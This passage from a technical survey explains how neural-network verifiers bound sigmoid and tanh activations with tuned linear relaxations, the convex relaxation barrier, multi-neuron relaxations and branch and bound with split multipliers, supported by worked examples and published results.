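Their experiments measured the certified radius, the largest ε for which the verifier can prove that an image's label doesn't change. They found it by binary search and averaged it over images. They compared CROWN, Fastened CROWN and a linear program that used up to three upper and three lower lines for each sigmoid. To compare times, they ran Fastened CROWN and the linear program on the same type of processor. The networks classified either MNIST digits or measurements from electric motors (the Sensorless Drive Diagnosis data).

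| Sigmoid network (layers × neurons) | CROWN | Fastened CROWN | Linear program | Fastened CROWN, seconds per image | Linear program, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor data, 4×20 | 0.1019 | 0.1418 | 0.1388 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Motor data, 8×20 | 0.0858 | 0.1618 | 0.1626 | 4.2 | 32 |
| Motor data, 12×20 | 0.0782 | 0.1510 | 0.1081 | 8.7 | 153 |
| MNIST, 5×20 | 0.0153 | 0.0174 | 0.0170 | 1.4 | 17 |
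| MNIST, 20×20 | 0.0131 | 0.0166 | 0.0153 | 45 | 1,860 |
| MNIST, 5×100 | 0.0156 | 0.0186 | 0.0177 | 13 | 1,319 |
| MNIST, 7×100 | 0.0140 | 0.0168 | no result | 42 | over 10,000 |

On the motor data, the gain in certified radius from tuning grew with depth, from 39% at four layers to 93% at twelve. On CIFAR-10 networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, the gains were 18%, 21% and 38% at four, six and eight layers. The linear program was too slow to run on these networks. The gain probably grows with depth because tighter intervals at each layer allow better lines in the next.

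Fastened CROWN's advantage over the linear program was specific to S-shaped activations. On the 12-layer ReLU network for the motor data, the linear program reached 0.2740 and Fastened CROWN 0.2496. This is probably because two lower lines and one upper line describe a ReLU's tightest convex relaxation exactly, while three lines on each side only approximate a sigmoid's.

Small differences between the two methods may not be reliable. On the 5×100 sigmoid network with 2-norm perturbations, the linear program did 23% worse than CROWN, although its extra lines should have helped. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the solver may not have converged or that the random selection of images caused the difference. The same effects could account for part of the gap between 0.0186 and 0.0177, but they are much less likely to explain the hundredfold difference in running time or the gains over CROWN on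 every sigmoid network tested.

### α-CROWN

*Fast and Complete* introduced α-CROWN for ReLU networks about a year later. It adjusts α, the slope of each ReLU's lower line. The verifier computes gradients by automatic differentiation and clips each α to [0, 1].

The main change from Fastened CROWN is that α-CROWN can tune the lines that determine each neuron's interval by their effect on the output, instead of only to tighten that interval. It also runs on a GPU, where, according to the paper, bounding can be one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving a linear program. The paper's verifier uses the method inside branch and bound, where it must bound thousands of subdomains.

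Its implementation later included S-shaped activations. When König, Zhang and colleagues ran the experiments for *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (2024), α-optimization was available for sigmoid but not for tanh. By 2026, Kern and colleagues could test it on both.

### α-sig

Chevalier and colleagues presented α-sig in 2024, saying that no verifier had an explicitly tunable and maximally tight relaxation of the sigmoid. Fastened CROWN had already used tangent points to describe the same set of lines five years earlier. The new parts of α-sig were a formula that gives the intercept directly from the slope and a fast way to find the steepest sound slope.

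They tested it on randomly generated networks with four sigmoid layers and between 5 and 1,000 neurons per layer. The task was to find a lower bound on the sum of the outputs when every input can vary between −1 and 1. Both α-sig and α-CROWN took 300 steps. The first experiment used five networks of each size with progressively smaller random weights, and the second used five of each size with the same spread of weights. In the table, a positive percentage means α-sig gave the tighter bound.

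| Neurons per layer | Difference, shrinking weights | Difference, constant spread | α-CROWN, seconds | α-sig, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −31.8% to +8.0% | −33.0% to +17.9% | 37.4 | 0.10 |
| 10 | −28.1% to +14.6% | −2.7% to +28.1% | 37.8 | 0.11 |
| 50 | −9.6% to +0.8% | +0.5% to +1.3% | 38.3 | 0.17 |
| 100 | −1.6% to +0.4% | +0.5% to +0.7% | 37.9 | 0.40 |
| 500 | +0.03% to +1.1% | +0.97% to +1.02% | 53.4 | 2.7 |
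| 1,000 | +0.06% to +0.8% | +0.09% to +0.2% | 82.9 | 10.0 |

On the larger networks, α-sig was consistently tighter than α-CROWN, but by about 1% at most. On the smallest networks it was often much looser, especially when the weights were small. Chevalier and colleagues attribute this to its starting intervals. They computed these once by interval bound propagation, to test α-sig without good intervals, while α-CROWN computed tighter ones. Tuning the lines therefore could not fully make up for loose intervals.

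The speedups, from 8 times on the largest networks to 360 times on the smallest, are hard to interpret. α-sig was written in Julia and compared with an existing α-CROWN implementation that took about 37 seconds even with five neurons per layer. That time hardly changed up to 100 neurons, so most of it was probably fixed overhead. The eightfold speedup on the largest networks is more informative, but α-CROWN also did more work there to tighten the intervals.

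### Tuning two numbers instead of thousands

König and colleagues tune two numbers that all the neurons share, a starting point and a multiplier, rather than using a fixed rule or a separate parameter for every line. For each neuron, the verifier tries the tangent at the starting point. As long as the line is unsound, it multiplies the point by the multiplier and tries again. The neurons can still end up with different tangent points because their intervals differ.

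For the lower line of tanh on [−2, 2], a search with a starting point of −0.5 and a multiplier of 1.5 would try −0.5, −0.75 and −1.125. Only the last is sound, and it would give a lower bound of −0.731 for tanh(x) − 0.5x. A starting point of −0.881 would be sound immediately and give the optimal bound of −0.266. A single neuron needs only one good starting point, but a network has to share one among neurons whose best starting points differ.

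König and colleagues choose the two numbers with SMAC, a program that fits a statistical model to the results of earlier trials and uses it to pick the next. SMAC needs only the final bound from each trial, not gradients. They ran 150 trials for each image, so the result is not a rule that a verifier could prepare once for a network and reuse.

The experiments used the first 100 images on each of four networks from the ERAN benchmark collection, with four perturbation sizes per network. The baseline was CROWN, with α-optimization for the sigmoid networks.

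| Network | ε | Average bound, baseline | Average bound, tuned | Images proved, baseline | Images proved, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 convolutional, sigmoid | 0.0313 | −15.611 | −5.506 | 0 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 convolutional, sigmoid | 0.0078 | −0.709 | −0.702 | 29 | 31 |
| CIFAR-10 6×500, sigmoid | 0.0039 | −6.731 | −5.915 | 5 | 8 |
| MNIST convolutional, sigmoid | 0.06 | −0.110 | −0.070 | 54 | 54 |
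| CIFAR-10 convolutional, tanh | 0.0039 | −2.299 | −2.259 | 15 | 16 |

Across all 16 combinations, the number of proofs rose from 252 to 260 out of 1,600. The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 25% in the bound, looks larger than this partly because the paper divides each gain by the new bound. The change from −15.611 to −5.506 therefore counts as 184%, although it removes 65% of the original shortfall. Most of the improved bounds were still well below zero, so those images remained unproved.

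Even so, two shared numbers improved on a baseline that tuned its lines by gradient ascent. In the first row, the baseline's ascent stopped far from the best available bound. The non-convexity of the problem could explain this, but so could an unsuitable learning rate or too few steps. König and colleagues suggest tuning the learning rate together with their two numbers.

### Recent methods

Kern and colleagues (2026) give the most direct recent comparison for sigmoid and tanh. They tested SLiR, with exact intercepts, against α-CROWN on two MNIST networks with six layers of 500 neurons, using 100 images, ε = 8/255 and 20 gradient steps per bound.

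| Method | Sigmoid, before tuning | Sigmoid, after tuning | Tanh, before tuning | Tanh, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 27 | 33 | 10 | 20 |
| SLiR | 29 | 33 | 16 | 21 |

Before tuning, SLiR verified more images because it starts from slopes that minimize the area between the two lines. After tuning, the methods verified almost the same number, so the starting lines and the choice of parameter made little difference to the final count. Tuning itself had a larger effect, doubling the number of proofs for α-CROWN on the tanh network. For the sigmoid network, tuning increased α-CROWN's total time from 16 seconds to 3,185 seconds on four processor cores, about 195 times as long, for six more proofs. SLiR took 4,966 seconds to reach the same count.

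Schwartz, Nagesh and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, keep more of the curve's shape by replacing each activation with a function made of several straight pieces plus a bounded error. More pieces give a smaller error but a harder verification problem. They therefore fix the total number of pieces and distribute them among the neurons to minimize the worst-case error of the whole network, which is a variant of the knapsack problem. Solvers then handle the piecewise linear functions by considering cases, so the extra accuracy requires a combinatorial search, which tuning a single pair of lines avoids.

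## What no choice of lines can achieve

Tuned lines give the true minimum for a single neuron, but with several neurons their bound is often below it. In the sigmoid network of the first section, the best bound from any pair of lines is 0.110, but the true minimum is 0.138. This gap comes from replacing each neuron's curve separately, so better gradient ascent would not close it.

### Why the envelopes set a ceiling

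Suppose the pre-activation intervals stay fixed. On each interval, the lower envelope is the greatest convex function that never exceeds the curve, and the upper envelope is the smallest concave function that never falls below it. For tanh on [−2, 2], the lower envelope follows the curve from −2 to the limit tangent point at −0.770, then follows the tangent to the curve's right endpoint. The upper envelope is the reflection of the lower one through the origin.

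The ceiling follows in three steps.

1. Every sound lower line lies on or below the lower envelope, and every sound upper line lies on or above the upper one. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, prove that the lower envelope at each point is exactly the greatest height that any sound lower line reaches there.
2. A backward pass cannot give more than the minimum of the relaxed problem, in which each neuron's output may take any value between its two lines.
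3. Replacing the lines by the envelopes removes points from the relaxed problem and adds none, so its minimum can only rise or stay the same.

No choice of lines can therefore give a tighter bound than the envelopes do. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to all verifiers that relax one activation at a time, whether they use bound propagation or a linear programming solver.

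A verifier can also bound the original problem through its Lagrangian dual, without first relaxing the curves. It replaces the equation y = σ(z) for each neuron with a penalty for violating it, weighted by a multiplier, and searches for the multipliers that give the highest bound. Salman and colleagues prove that for sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and several other activations, the best multipliers give exactly the envelope bound.

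### When tuning reaches the ceiling

The argument so far gives only an inequality. Lyu and colleagues proved that the backward pass is equivalent to a linear program that uses the same single line on each side, but this leaves open whether the best single lines can match a curved envelope.

For S-shaped activations, under a condition on the intervals, tangent lines can give a bound as tight as the one from the envelopes. In the last activation layer, the output weights fix the sign of every coefficient, so each neuron needs only its upper or its lower line. At any input z, the tangent to the envelope at z has the same height as the envelope. The verifier has to choose its tangents before the worst-case input is determined, but the bound is concave in the slopes and linear in the inputs, so by the minimax theorem one set of slopes does as well as choosing them afterwards. With those slopes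 fixed, the bound is a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, and the same argument applies to that layer.

The condition is that the relaxations of the earlier layers already keep each z inside its interval. This holds if the verifier computed every interval by a backward pass through the same earlier intervals. The condition can fail when the interval is narrower than the earlier layers imply, as it is after a split. The best line may then meet the curve only at an endpoint, without being tangent to it there. Lyu and colleagues leave such lines out of their search, so only the inequality is certain for their tangents in that case.

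The equality also holds only for the best lines, and gradient ascent may stop at worse ones in a deep network. Chevalier and colleagues describe α-sig as the tightest possible relaxation of each sigmoid, which is correct for single neurons but does not make the bound on the whole network exact.

### Two neurons with the same input

The smallest example of the ceiling has two hidden neurons that receive the same input x from [−2, 2], with output weights +1 and −1:

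h(x) = tanh(x) − tanh(x).

The true value is 0 everywhere. The lower bound uses a lower line on the first neuron, because its weight is positive, and an upper line on the second, because its weight is negative. By symmetry, the best tangent points are mirror images, so the two lines have the same slope and the terms in x cancel.

| Lower and upper tangent points | Slope of both lines | Bound on h |
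|---|---|---|
| −2 and 2 | 0.071 | −1.645 |
| −1 and 1 | 0.420 | −0.683 |
| −0.770 and 0.770 | 0.582 | −0.398 |

The last row uses the limit tangent points, and any steeper line would cut through the curve. No choice of lines can give a lower bound above −0.398, because the envelopes lie at −0.199 and 0.199 at x = 0, so the relaxed problem allows h = −0.398. Lines alone therefore cannot prove that h(x) + 0.3 > 0, even though the property holds by a wide margin.

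The relaxation keeps track of the shared input, so the terms in x cancel, but it doesn't require the same input to produce the same output. At x = 0, it allows the first neuron to output −0.199 while the second outputs 0.199, although both actually output 0. The verifier relaxes each neuron separately, so no constraint connects the two errors.

A program could simplify this network by merging the duplicate neurons, but near-duplicates cause almost the same loss of precision. If the second neuron receives x − 0.1 instead of x, the function tanh(x) − tanh(x − 0.1) has a minimum of 0.006 on [−2, 2], yet no choice of lines can prove a lower bound above −0.370.

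For a single neuron, the region between the envelopes is the convex hull of the neuron's curve, so a linear function has the same minimum over the region as over the curve. Two neurons that both compute tanh x from the same input give a curve in three dimensions, the points (x, tanh x, tanh x). Every point in this curve's convex hull has equal outputs, but relaxing each neuron separately gives a larger region that also contains points with unequal outputs.

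The size of the loss depends on the weights. With output weights of +10 and −10, the true value is still 0, but the ceiling falls to −3.98.

### Narrower intervals raise the ceiling

All of this assumes fixed intervals. A verifier that also tunes the lines of earlier layers to narrow later intervals can reach a higher bound, because an envelope fits the curve more closely on a narrower interval.

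A second layer added to the example shows by how much. Let v = tanh(x) − tanh(x) be the input to two more neurons, with

h = tanh(v) − tanh(v).

The verifier first needs an interval for v, and that interval depends on its lines in the first layer.

| First-layer tangent points | Proved interval for v | Ceiling on h |
|---|---|---|
| −2 and 2 | [−1.645, 1.645] | −0.294 |
| −0.770 and 0.770 | [−0.398, 0.398] | −0.010 |

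A convex solver given the wide interval from the first row returns −0.294, even with the exact envelopes in both layers. Its first-layer constraints imply that v stays within [−0.398, 0.398], but its second-layer envelopes were built from the wide interval before the solver started. Tuning the first-layer lines and then rebuilding the second-layer envelopes gives −0.010. This is how the tuned backward pass in *Fast and Complete* could beat a linear program with the initial intervals.

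The result is consistent with the ceiling, because the ceiling is defined for given intervals. Fastened CROWN often certified larger regions than a linear program on sigmoid networks, which may also be partly because the two methods could arrive at different intervals.

Joint optimization takes more computation because it recomputes the intervals at every step. In a network with six hidden layers of 500 neurons, the first-layer intervals are exact, so only the 2,500 neurons in the other five layers need new bounds. Each needs a lower and an upper bound, so one joint step takes 5,000 backward passes. With frozen intervals, a step takes one pass for each output bound. A GPU can process many passes at once, but the verifier must store the intermediate results of all of them to compute the gradients. Passes for later layers are also longer, so the total work grows with the square of the depth,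 as Salman and colleagues point out. A compromise that takes less computation is to tune the intervals once and then freeze them.

Joint tuning cannot give a narrower interval at any layer than a solver that works layer by layer, computing the tightest interval the envelopes allow for every neuron and using the results in the next layer. The first-layer intervals are exact, and wider intervals and looser relaxations in one layer can only widen the intervals in the next. The solver's output bound is therefore the limit for any method that relaxes neurons one at a time and derives its intervals in this way.

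### How low the ceiling is in practice

Salman and colleagues measured this higher limit on ReLU networks. They solved a linear program for each interval endpoint of every hidden neuron and then for the output, using a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes and more than 22 years of processor time. They compared the result with a faster method that sets its lines by a fixed rule.

They measured robust error, the share of test images for which some change of size ε or less leads to a wrong label. An attack that finds such changes gives a lower bound on this share, and a verifier gives an upper bound. The table shows results for differently trained MNIST networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

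| Training | ε | Lower bound, attack | Upper bound, linear programs | Upper bound, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To be easy to verify | 0.1 | 13.39% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

In the first two rows, the linear programs reduced an uncertainty of about 55 percentage points by about 10. Part of what remains could come from a weak attack. But an exact solver, stopped after an hour per image, proved that the error in the first row was at most 48.67%, so at least 17 points of the 65.70% come from the relaxation.

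The last row shows that the gap depends heavily on training. The exact solver finished on that network and gave 14.45%, so the linear programs' result is less than 3 percentage points too high. A network trained to be verified with a relaxation can be easy to verify even though there is a limit to how tight the relaxation can be.

The theorems cover sigmoid and tanh, but these measurements are for ReLU networks. The envelopes of S-shaped functions are curved, so linear programs can only approximate the ceiling, and the ReLU percentages do not apply.

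### Relaxing several neurons together

A verifier can get tighter bounds than any choice of lines allows by narrowing intervals, splitting them, or relaxing neurons in groups. In the two-neuron example, one joint constraint requiring the outputs to be equal gives the exact answer of 0 without any split.

Early multi-neuron methods handled only ReLU. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, extended the idea to sigmoid, tanh and other bounded activations. Their verifier works through each activation layer in four steps:

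1. It chooses overlapping groups of neurons, usually three to five at a time.
2. For each group, it encloses the possible inputs in a region defined by bounds on the inputs and on their sums and differences. A group of k neurons needs 3ᵏ − 1 such constraints, which is 26 for three neurons and 242 for five.
3. It cuts this region into pieces, bounds each activation by lines on every piece, and computes a convex region that contains all the pieces.
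4. It adds the constraints from all the groups to a linear program, which gives the final bound.

In step 2 of the two-neuron example, the verifier would record that the difference between the inputs is zero, but the single-neuron relaxation cannot use this fact. Step 3 still bounds each activation with lines, so the verifier would recover the equality of the outputs only approximately. The cuts in step 3 do not create subdomains, because the verifier merges the pieces before it continues.

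Müller and colleagues report that PRIMA verified up to 30% more images than earlier work on sigmoid networks and up to 34% more on tanh networks. They report an improvement on every sigmoid and tanh benchmark they tried, while on ReLU networks PRIMA was sometimes only competitive with the best existing tools.

PRIMA takes more computation than bound propagation for several reasons. A layer of 500 neurons contains about 20.7 million possible groups of three, so PRIMA has to select a small fraction of them. Computing an exact convex hull takes time exponential in the dimension, which is 2k for a group of k neurons because each neuron has an input and an output. PRIMA therefore uses an approximate hull whose running time grows with the fourth power of the number of input constraints. The hull is harder to compute for smooth activations than for ReLU because each added output doubles the number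 of corner points. The verifier then still has to solve a linear program, which bound propagation avoids.

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) reduces this computation by using joint bounds for only a small subset of neurons, chosen by a heuristic, and single-neuron bounds for the rest. This suggests that the computation needed for joint relaxation is still an obstacle five years after PRIMA.

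Another approach still relaxes one neuron at a time, but it relaxes the activation function together with the weighted sum that feeds it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) does this for ReLU, so the relaxation depends on all the neuron's inputs instead of only on z. Its fast propagation algorithm beat the strongest possible method subject to the barrier. *Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks* (2024) looks for tighter relaxations of this general kind that also cover S-shaped activations.

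### Why joint relaxations have limits too

Larger groups of neurons tighten the relaxation, but its error can still be arbitrarily large even when each group is a whole layer. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove this in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* for an ideal relaxation that replaces every layer by its exact convex hull.

Their ReLU example has two inputs in [−1, 1] and two hidden neurons with outputs u₁ and u₂. The network can produce the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not (1, 1). Any convex region that contains the first two pairs also contains (1, 1), which is halfway between them. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose true minimum is 1. The relaxed minimum is 0, at (1, 1). Multiplying the output weights by a constant multiplies the gap between the two minimums by the same constant.

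For sigmoid and tanh, Mao and colleagues build networks that approximate this kind of construction closely enough to keep the error, and they extend the result to relaxations that span several layers at once. If a relaxation covers any fixed fraction of the layers short of the whole network, its error can be made arbitrarily large by the choice of sigmoid or tanh network. They call this the universal convex barrier. The proofs construct special networks, so they do not imply that joint relaxations fail on trained ones. In the two-neuron example, the ideal joint relaxation is exact.

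An efficient exact method is also unlikely, since robust verification of sigmoid and tanh networks is NP-complete. For arctan, another S-shaped activation, *Iterated Narrow Networks* reports that exact verification is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

Even so, joint relaxations can prove bounds that single-neuron ones cannot. The function max(x₁, x₂) on inputs between 0 and 1 never exceeds 1. A ReLU network can compute it as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), for which the tightest single-neuron relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, while a joint relaxation gives exactly 1. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that single-neuron relaxations can be exact for convex piecewise linear functions of one variable, with the right network. Mao and colleagues note that no ReLU network gives exact bounds for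 the maximum of two variables under a single-neuron relaxation.

Joint relaxations can also reduce the number of splits. To bound the maximum of d inputs exactly, branch and bound needs 2^(d−1) subproblems with single-neuron relaxations but only one with the ideal joint relaxation. Mao and colleagues prove more generally that, in the worst case, the joint relaxation never needs more subproblems than the single-neuron one. Their proof covers only ReLU networks.

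## What a split changes

The limit on what tuning the tangent points can achieve holds only while the pre-activation intervals stay fixed. A split changes that limit because it replaces one interval with two narrower ones, and the verifier builds new envelopes on each.

In the sigmoid network of the first section, with the constant in h lowered to 1.28, the true minimum is 0.018 but the best bound from any pair of lines is −0.010. The bound is loose because the first neuron's lower line, the chord on [0, 4], runs well below the curve. If the verifier splits this neuron's interval at 2, the chord on [0, 2] is steeper and closer to the curve. The best tangent point for the second neuron then moves from 2.68 to 2.13, and the bound on this subdomain rises to 0.017. On the other subdomain, where z₁ lies in [2, 4], the bound is at least 0.19. Both bounds are positive, so one split proves a property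 that no pair of lines can prove on the full interval.

Splitting the second neuron instead would not improve the bound. The bound uses an upper line for this neuron, and the neuron's upper envelope on [0, 4] is already the curve itself, so the bound would stay at −0.010 on whichever piece contained z₂ = 2.68. A split therefore helps only where a neuron's relaxation is loose on the side that the bound uses.

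### New envelopes and new tangent points

For tanh on [−2, 2], the gap between the envelopes is 0.398 throughout the middle of the interval. The table shows how splitting the interval at 0 changes the gap and the sound tangent points.

| Interval | Lower line | Upper line | Largest gap between envelopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, 2] | tangent at any d in [−2, −0.770] | tangent at any d in [0.770, 2] | 0.398 |
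| [−2, 0] | tangent at any d in [−2, 0] | chord | 0.283 |
| [0, 2] | chord | tangent at any d in [0, 2] | 0.283 |

The tangent at 0.3 is unsound as an upper line on [−2, 2] because it crosses the curve to the left of zero. The same line is sound on [0, 2], which excludes the inputs where it fails. Splitting at zero therefore gives gradient ascent new upper lines to choose from on [0, 2]. The only lower line left there is the chord, and the verifier can reduce its error only by narrowing the interval, either with another split or with tighter bounds from earlier layers.

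Shi and colleagues allow a cut at any point p between l and u, not only at zero. The cut gives the pieces [l, p] and [p, u].

### The error falls with the square of the width

Take a piece of width w from a to b, on one side of zero, and let e(z) be the vertical distance between the curve and its chord. This distance is zero at both ends. Because the chord is straight, e bends exactly as much as the curve does, so its second derivative has the size |σ″(z)|. If |σ″| had the same value k everywhere on the piece, e would be the parabola

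e(z) = (k/2)·(z − a)·(b − z),

which is highest at the midpoint, where it equals kw²/8.

On a real piece |σ″| varies, and the chord's largest error lies between the values of kw²/8 with k set to the smallest and the largest |σ″| on the piece. *Optimal Function Approximation with Relu Neural Networks* (2019) makes the same comparison with curves of constant second derivative to bound the error of approximating a convex function by n line segments. The smallest and largest |σ″| approach each other as the piece shrinks, so halving a narrow piece cuts the chord's error about fourfold.

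The largest |σ″| is 0.770 for tanh, at z = ±0.658, and 0.096 for the sigmoid, at z = ±1.317. A chord on a one-sided piece of width 1 therefore stays within 0.096 of tanh or 0.012 of the sigmoid.

The tangent at the midpoint of a piece also has an error of about kw²/8, at the two ends. But the verifier can move the tangent point towards the input that determines the bound, so the tangent's error often loosens the bound less than the chord's does.

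### The two-neuron example after splits

The network h(x) = tanh(x) − tanh(x) on [−2, 2] is zero everywhere, but without splitting, linear bounds on each tanh cannot prove a lower bound above −0.398. This is too loose to verify a property such as h(x) > −0.1. Both neurons take x as input, so splitting the range of x narrows both of their input intervals.

On the piece [0, 1], the calculation runs as follows. The first neuron's lower line is the chord from (0, 0) to (1, 0.7616):

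tanh(x) ≥ 0.7616·x.

The second neuron's upper line is a tangent. If its slope differs from 0.7616, the difference of the two lines slopes in x and is lower at one end of the piece. The best tangent is the one parallel to the chord. Solving 1 − tanh²(d) = 0.7616 gives tanh(d) = 0.4883 and d = 0.534. The intercept is 0.4883 − 0.7616·0.534 = 0.082, so

tanh(x) ≤ 0.7616·x + 0.082.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives h(x) ≥ −0.082. The 0.082 is the chord's largest error on [0, 1], because the tuned tangent adds no error at the input where the chord is worst. The same calculation on [1, 2] gives −0.043, and the pieces left of zero have the same bounds by symmetry. All four lower bounds are above −0.1, which proves the property.

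The table repeats the calculation for finer cuts. The worst piece always has a mirror image on the left.

| Equal pieces | Width w | Worst piece | kw²/8 with k = 0.770 | Worst bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | [−2, 2] | not applicable | −0.398 |
| 2 | 2 | [0, 2] | 0.385 | −0.283 |
| 4 | 1 | [0, 1] | 0.096 | −0.082 |
| 8 | 0.5 | [0.5, 1] | 0.024 | −0.023 |
| 16 | 0.25 | [0.5, 0.75] | 0.006 | −0.006 |

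The first split reduces the error by less than a third. The next two each reduce it about 3.5-fold, and the last reduces it 3.9-fold, close to the fourfold limit.

Tuning matters less as the pieces shrink. Fixing the tangent point at the midpoint of each piece would lower the worst bound from −0.283 to −0.342 for two pieces, and from −0.082 to −0.094 for four. Four pieces would therefore prove the property without tuning.

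Unequal pieces work better than equal ones because the curve is nearly straight around zero, so a piece centred there can be wider. Cutting at −0.7 and 0.7 gives a bound of −0.046 on the middle piece and −0.092 on each outer piece, so three pieces are enough. Four equal pieces need a cut at zero, which is the natural place to split a ReLU.

### Why the split has to enter the bound

In a deeper network, the verifier usually splits one neuron's interval rather than the input. The narrower interval gives that neuron tighter bounding lines. The split also restricts the input, because only some points of the box produce a value of z on this side of the split. An ordinary backward pass loses this restriction because, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes, it bounds each neuron independently.

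Suppose the verifier cuts the first neuron of the example to [0, 1] and leaves the second at [−2, 2]. The first neuron's lower line is again 0.7616·x. The second neuron's best upper line is the tangent at the limit tangent point, 0.5816·x + 0.199. Together they give

h(x) ≥ 0.180·x − 0.199.

The backward pass then minimizes the right-hand side over the whole input range, [−2, 2]. The minimum is −0.559, at x = −2. This is a valid bound for the subdomain, since including inputs outside it can only lower the minimum. But it is worse than the bound of −0.398 from before the split. The chord of the first neuron is steep because it fits the curve on [0, 1], and at x = −2 it lies far below the curve.

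Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solve this for ReLU networks with a multiplier for each split, and Shi and colleagues use the same device for general activations. Take a split at the point p, and the subdomain where z_j ≥ p for the neuron j that the verifier has cut. After replacing that layer's activations by lines, the backward pass has a bound of the form

h(x) ≥ B·z + c′.

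Every input in the subdomain satisfies p − z_j ≤ 0. Adding β·(p − z_j), for any number β ≥ 0, can therefore only lower the right-hand side:

h(x) ≥ B·z + c′ + β·(p − z_j).

In the subdomain where z_j ≥ p, the added term β·(p − z_j) changes the coefficient of z_j to B_j − β and increases the constant by β·p. In the other subdomain, where z_j ≤ p, the added term is β·(z_j − p), so the coefficient becomes B_j + β and the constant decreases by β·p. For a ReLU, p is zero and only the coefficient changes. The pass then continues to the input and minimizes over the whole box, including the inputs that the split excludes. At those inputs the added term is positive, which raises the bound where it was too low.

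In the example p = 0 and z₁ = x, so the bound becomes

h(x) ≥ (0.180 − β)·x − 0.199,

and its minimum over [−2, 2] is −0.199 − 2·|0.180 − β|.

| β | Input where the linear bound is lowest | Bound on the subdomain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −0.559 |
| 0.1 | −2 | −0.359 |
| 0.180 | all inputs equal | −0.199 |
| 0.3 | 2 | −0.439 |

The best split multiplier is 0.180, which cancels the slope. The interval [0, 1] also has the constraint z₁ ≤ 1, but the best multiplier for that constraint is zero.

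Gradient ascent finds β the same way it finds the tangent points. The derivative of the bound with respect to β is p − z_j, evaluated at the input where the linear bound is lowest. At β = 0 that input is −2, which violates the constraint by 2, so the derivative is 2 and β grows. Above 0.180 the lowest input is 2, which satisfies the constraint, so β shrinks. As with tangent points, every allowed β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any step. Wang and colleagues show that the bound is concave in the multipliers when the lines are fixed, so the ascent has no poor local maxima. They also prove that, for ReLU networks with fixed intervals, the best slopes and multipliers together give the same value as a linear program with the split constraints.

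### Narrowing the other intervals too

The best multiplier gives −0.199, still below the −0.1 the property needs. The remaining gap comes from the second neuron's upper line, which the verifier built for [−2, 2] although only inputs in [0, 1] are left. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), whose solver *GEAR* extends bound propagation to general optimization problems, point out that tuning multipliers cannot recover information lost when the verifier built the linear bounds.

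But the verifier can use the same multipliers to recompute the intervals. To find the second neuron's interval, it bounds z₂ = x under the constraint z₁ ≥ 0. The lower bound is −2 without a multiplier, and β = 1 raises it to x + 1·(0 − x) = 0. The constraint z₁ ≤ 1 gives an upper bound of 1 in the same way. On [0, 1] the second neuron's tangent is the same as in the full calculation above, and the final bound rises to −0.082, which proves the property on this subdomain.

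In this example, the worst bound stays at −0.398 as long as the second neuron keeps its interval [−2, 2], no matter how finely the verifier splits the first neuron or how well it tunes the multipliers. At x = −0.770, the first neuron's lower envelope touches the curve at −0.647, and the second neuron's upper envelope is at −0.249. Splitting the first neuron further cannot change either value. To improve the bound, the verifier must either narrow the second neuron's interval or split that neuron too.

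Narrowing intervals takes an extra pass for each endpoint the verifier recomputes. Shi and colleagues, following Wang and colleagues, update only the interval of the split neuron and use the multipliers to account for the split's other effects. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) instead tightens intervals throughout the network using linear constraints from bound propagation, with a GPU procedure that needs no external solver. It reports tighter bounds on several benchmarks and, in some cases, far fewer subproblems.

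### Subdomains without any inputs

Split constraints can contradict each other. If both neurons of the example have separate cuts, one subdomain requires z₁ ≥ 1 and z₂ ≤ 0, although both equal x. No input satisfies both constraints. With the same multiplier β on each constraint, the added terms are β·(1 − x) + β·(x − 0) = β. The bound then grows without limit as β grows, and the verifier can discard the subdomain as soon as the bound is positive.

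Without split multipliers, the pass returns a finite bound, possibly a negative one, even for an empty subdomain. *Fast and Complete* pointed out that branch and bound can therefore fail to settle a property even after soundly bounding every possible subdomain. Its verifier needed a linear programming solver to detect empty subdomains, and split multipliers make that solver unnecessary.

Wang and colleagues compared the two verifiers on a deep ReLU network for CIFAR-10. *Fast and Complete* explored 2,455 branches per property on average and took 106 seconds. β-CROWN, the method with multipliers, explored 205 and took 6 seconds with a common rule for choosing neurons. Other differences between the programs may have contributed to the gap. On two other networks, β-CROWN explored more branches on average but timed out less often than *Fast and Complete*, on 6% of properties versus 17% for one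 network and 3% versus 9% for the other.

### Smooth neurons never become exact

Wang and colleagues prove that their method finds the exact minimum once the verifier has split every ReLU whose interval contains zero. Sigmoid and tanh are still curved on every piece of a split interval, so no finite number of splits gives the same guarantee.

Finitely many splits can still prove a true property. The box is closed and h is continuous, so if h is positive everywhere, its minimum is positive. Once splitting reduces the total error below that minimum, every subdomain has a positive bound. The number of splits needed depends on this margin, which is not known in advance. In the two-neuron example, the property h > −0.1 needs four equal pieces and h > −0.001 needs about 40. A margin 100 times smaller needs 10 times as many pieces because the error falls with the square of the pieces' width.

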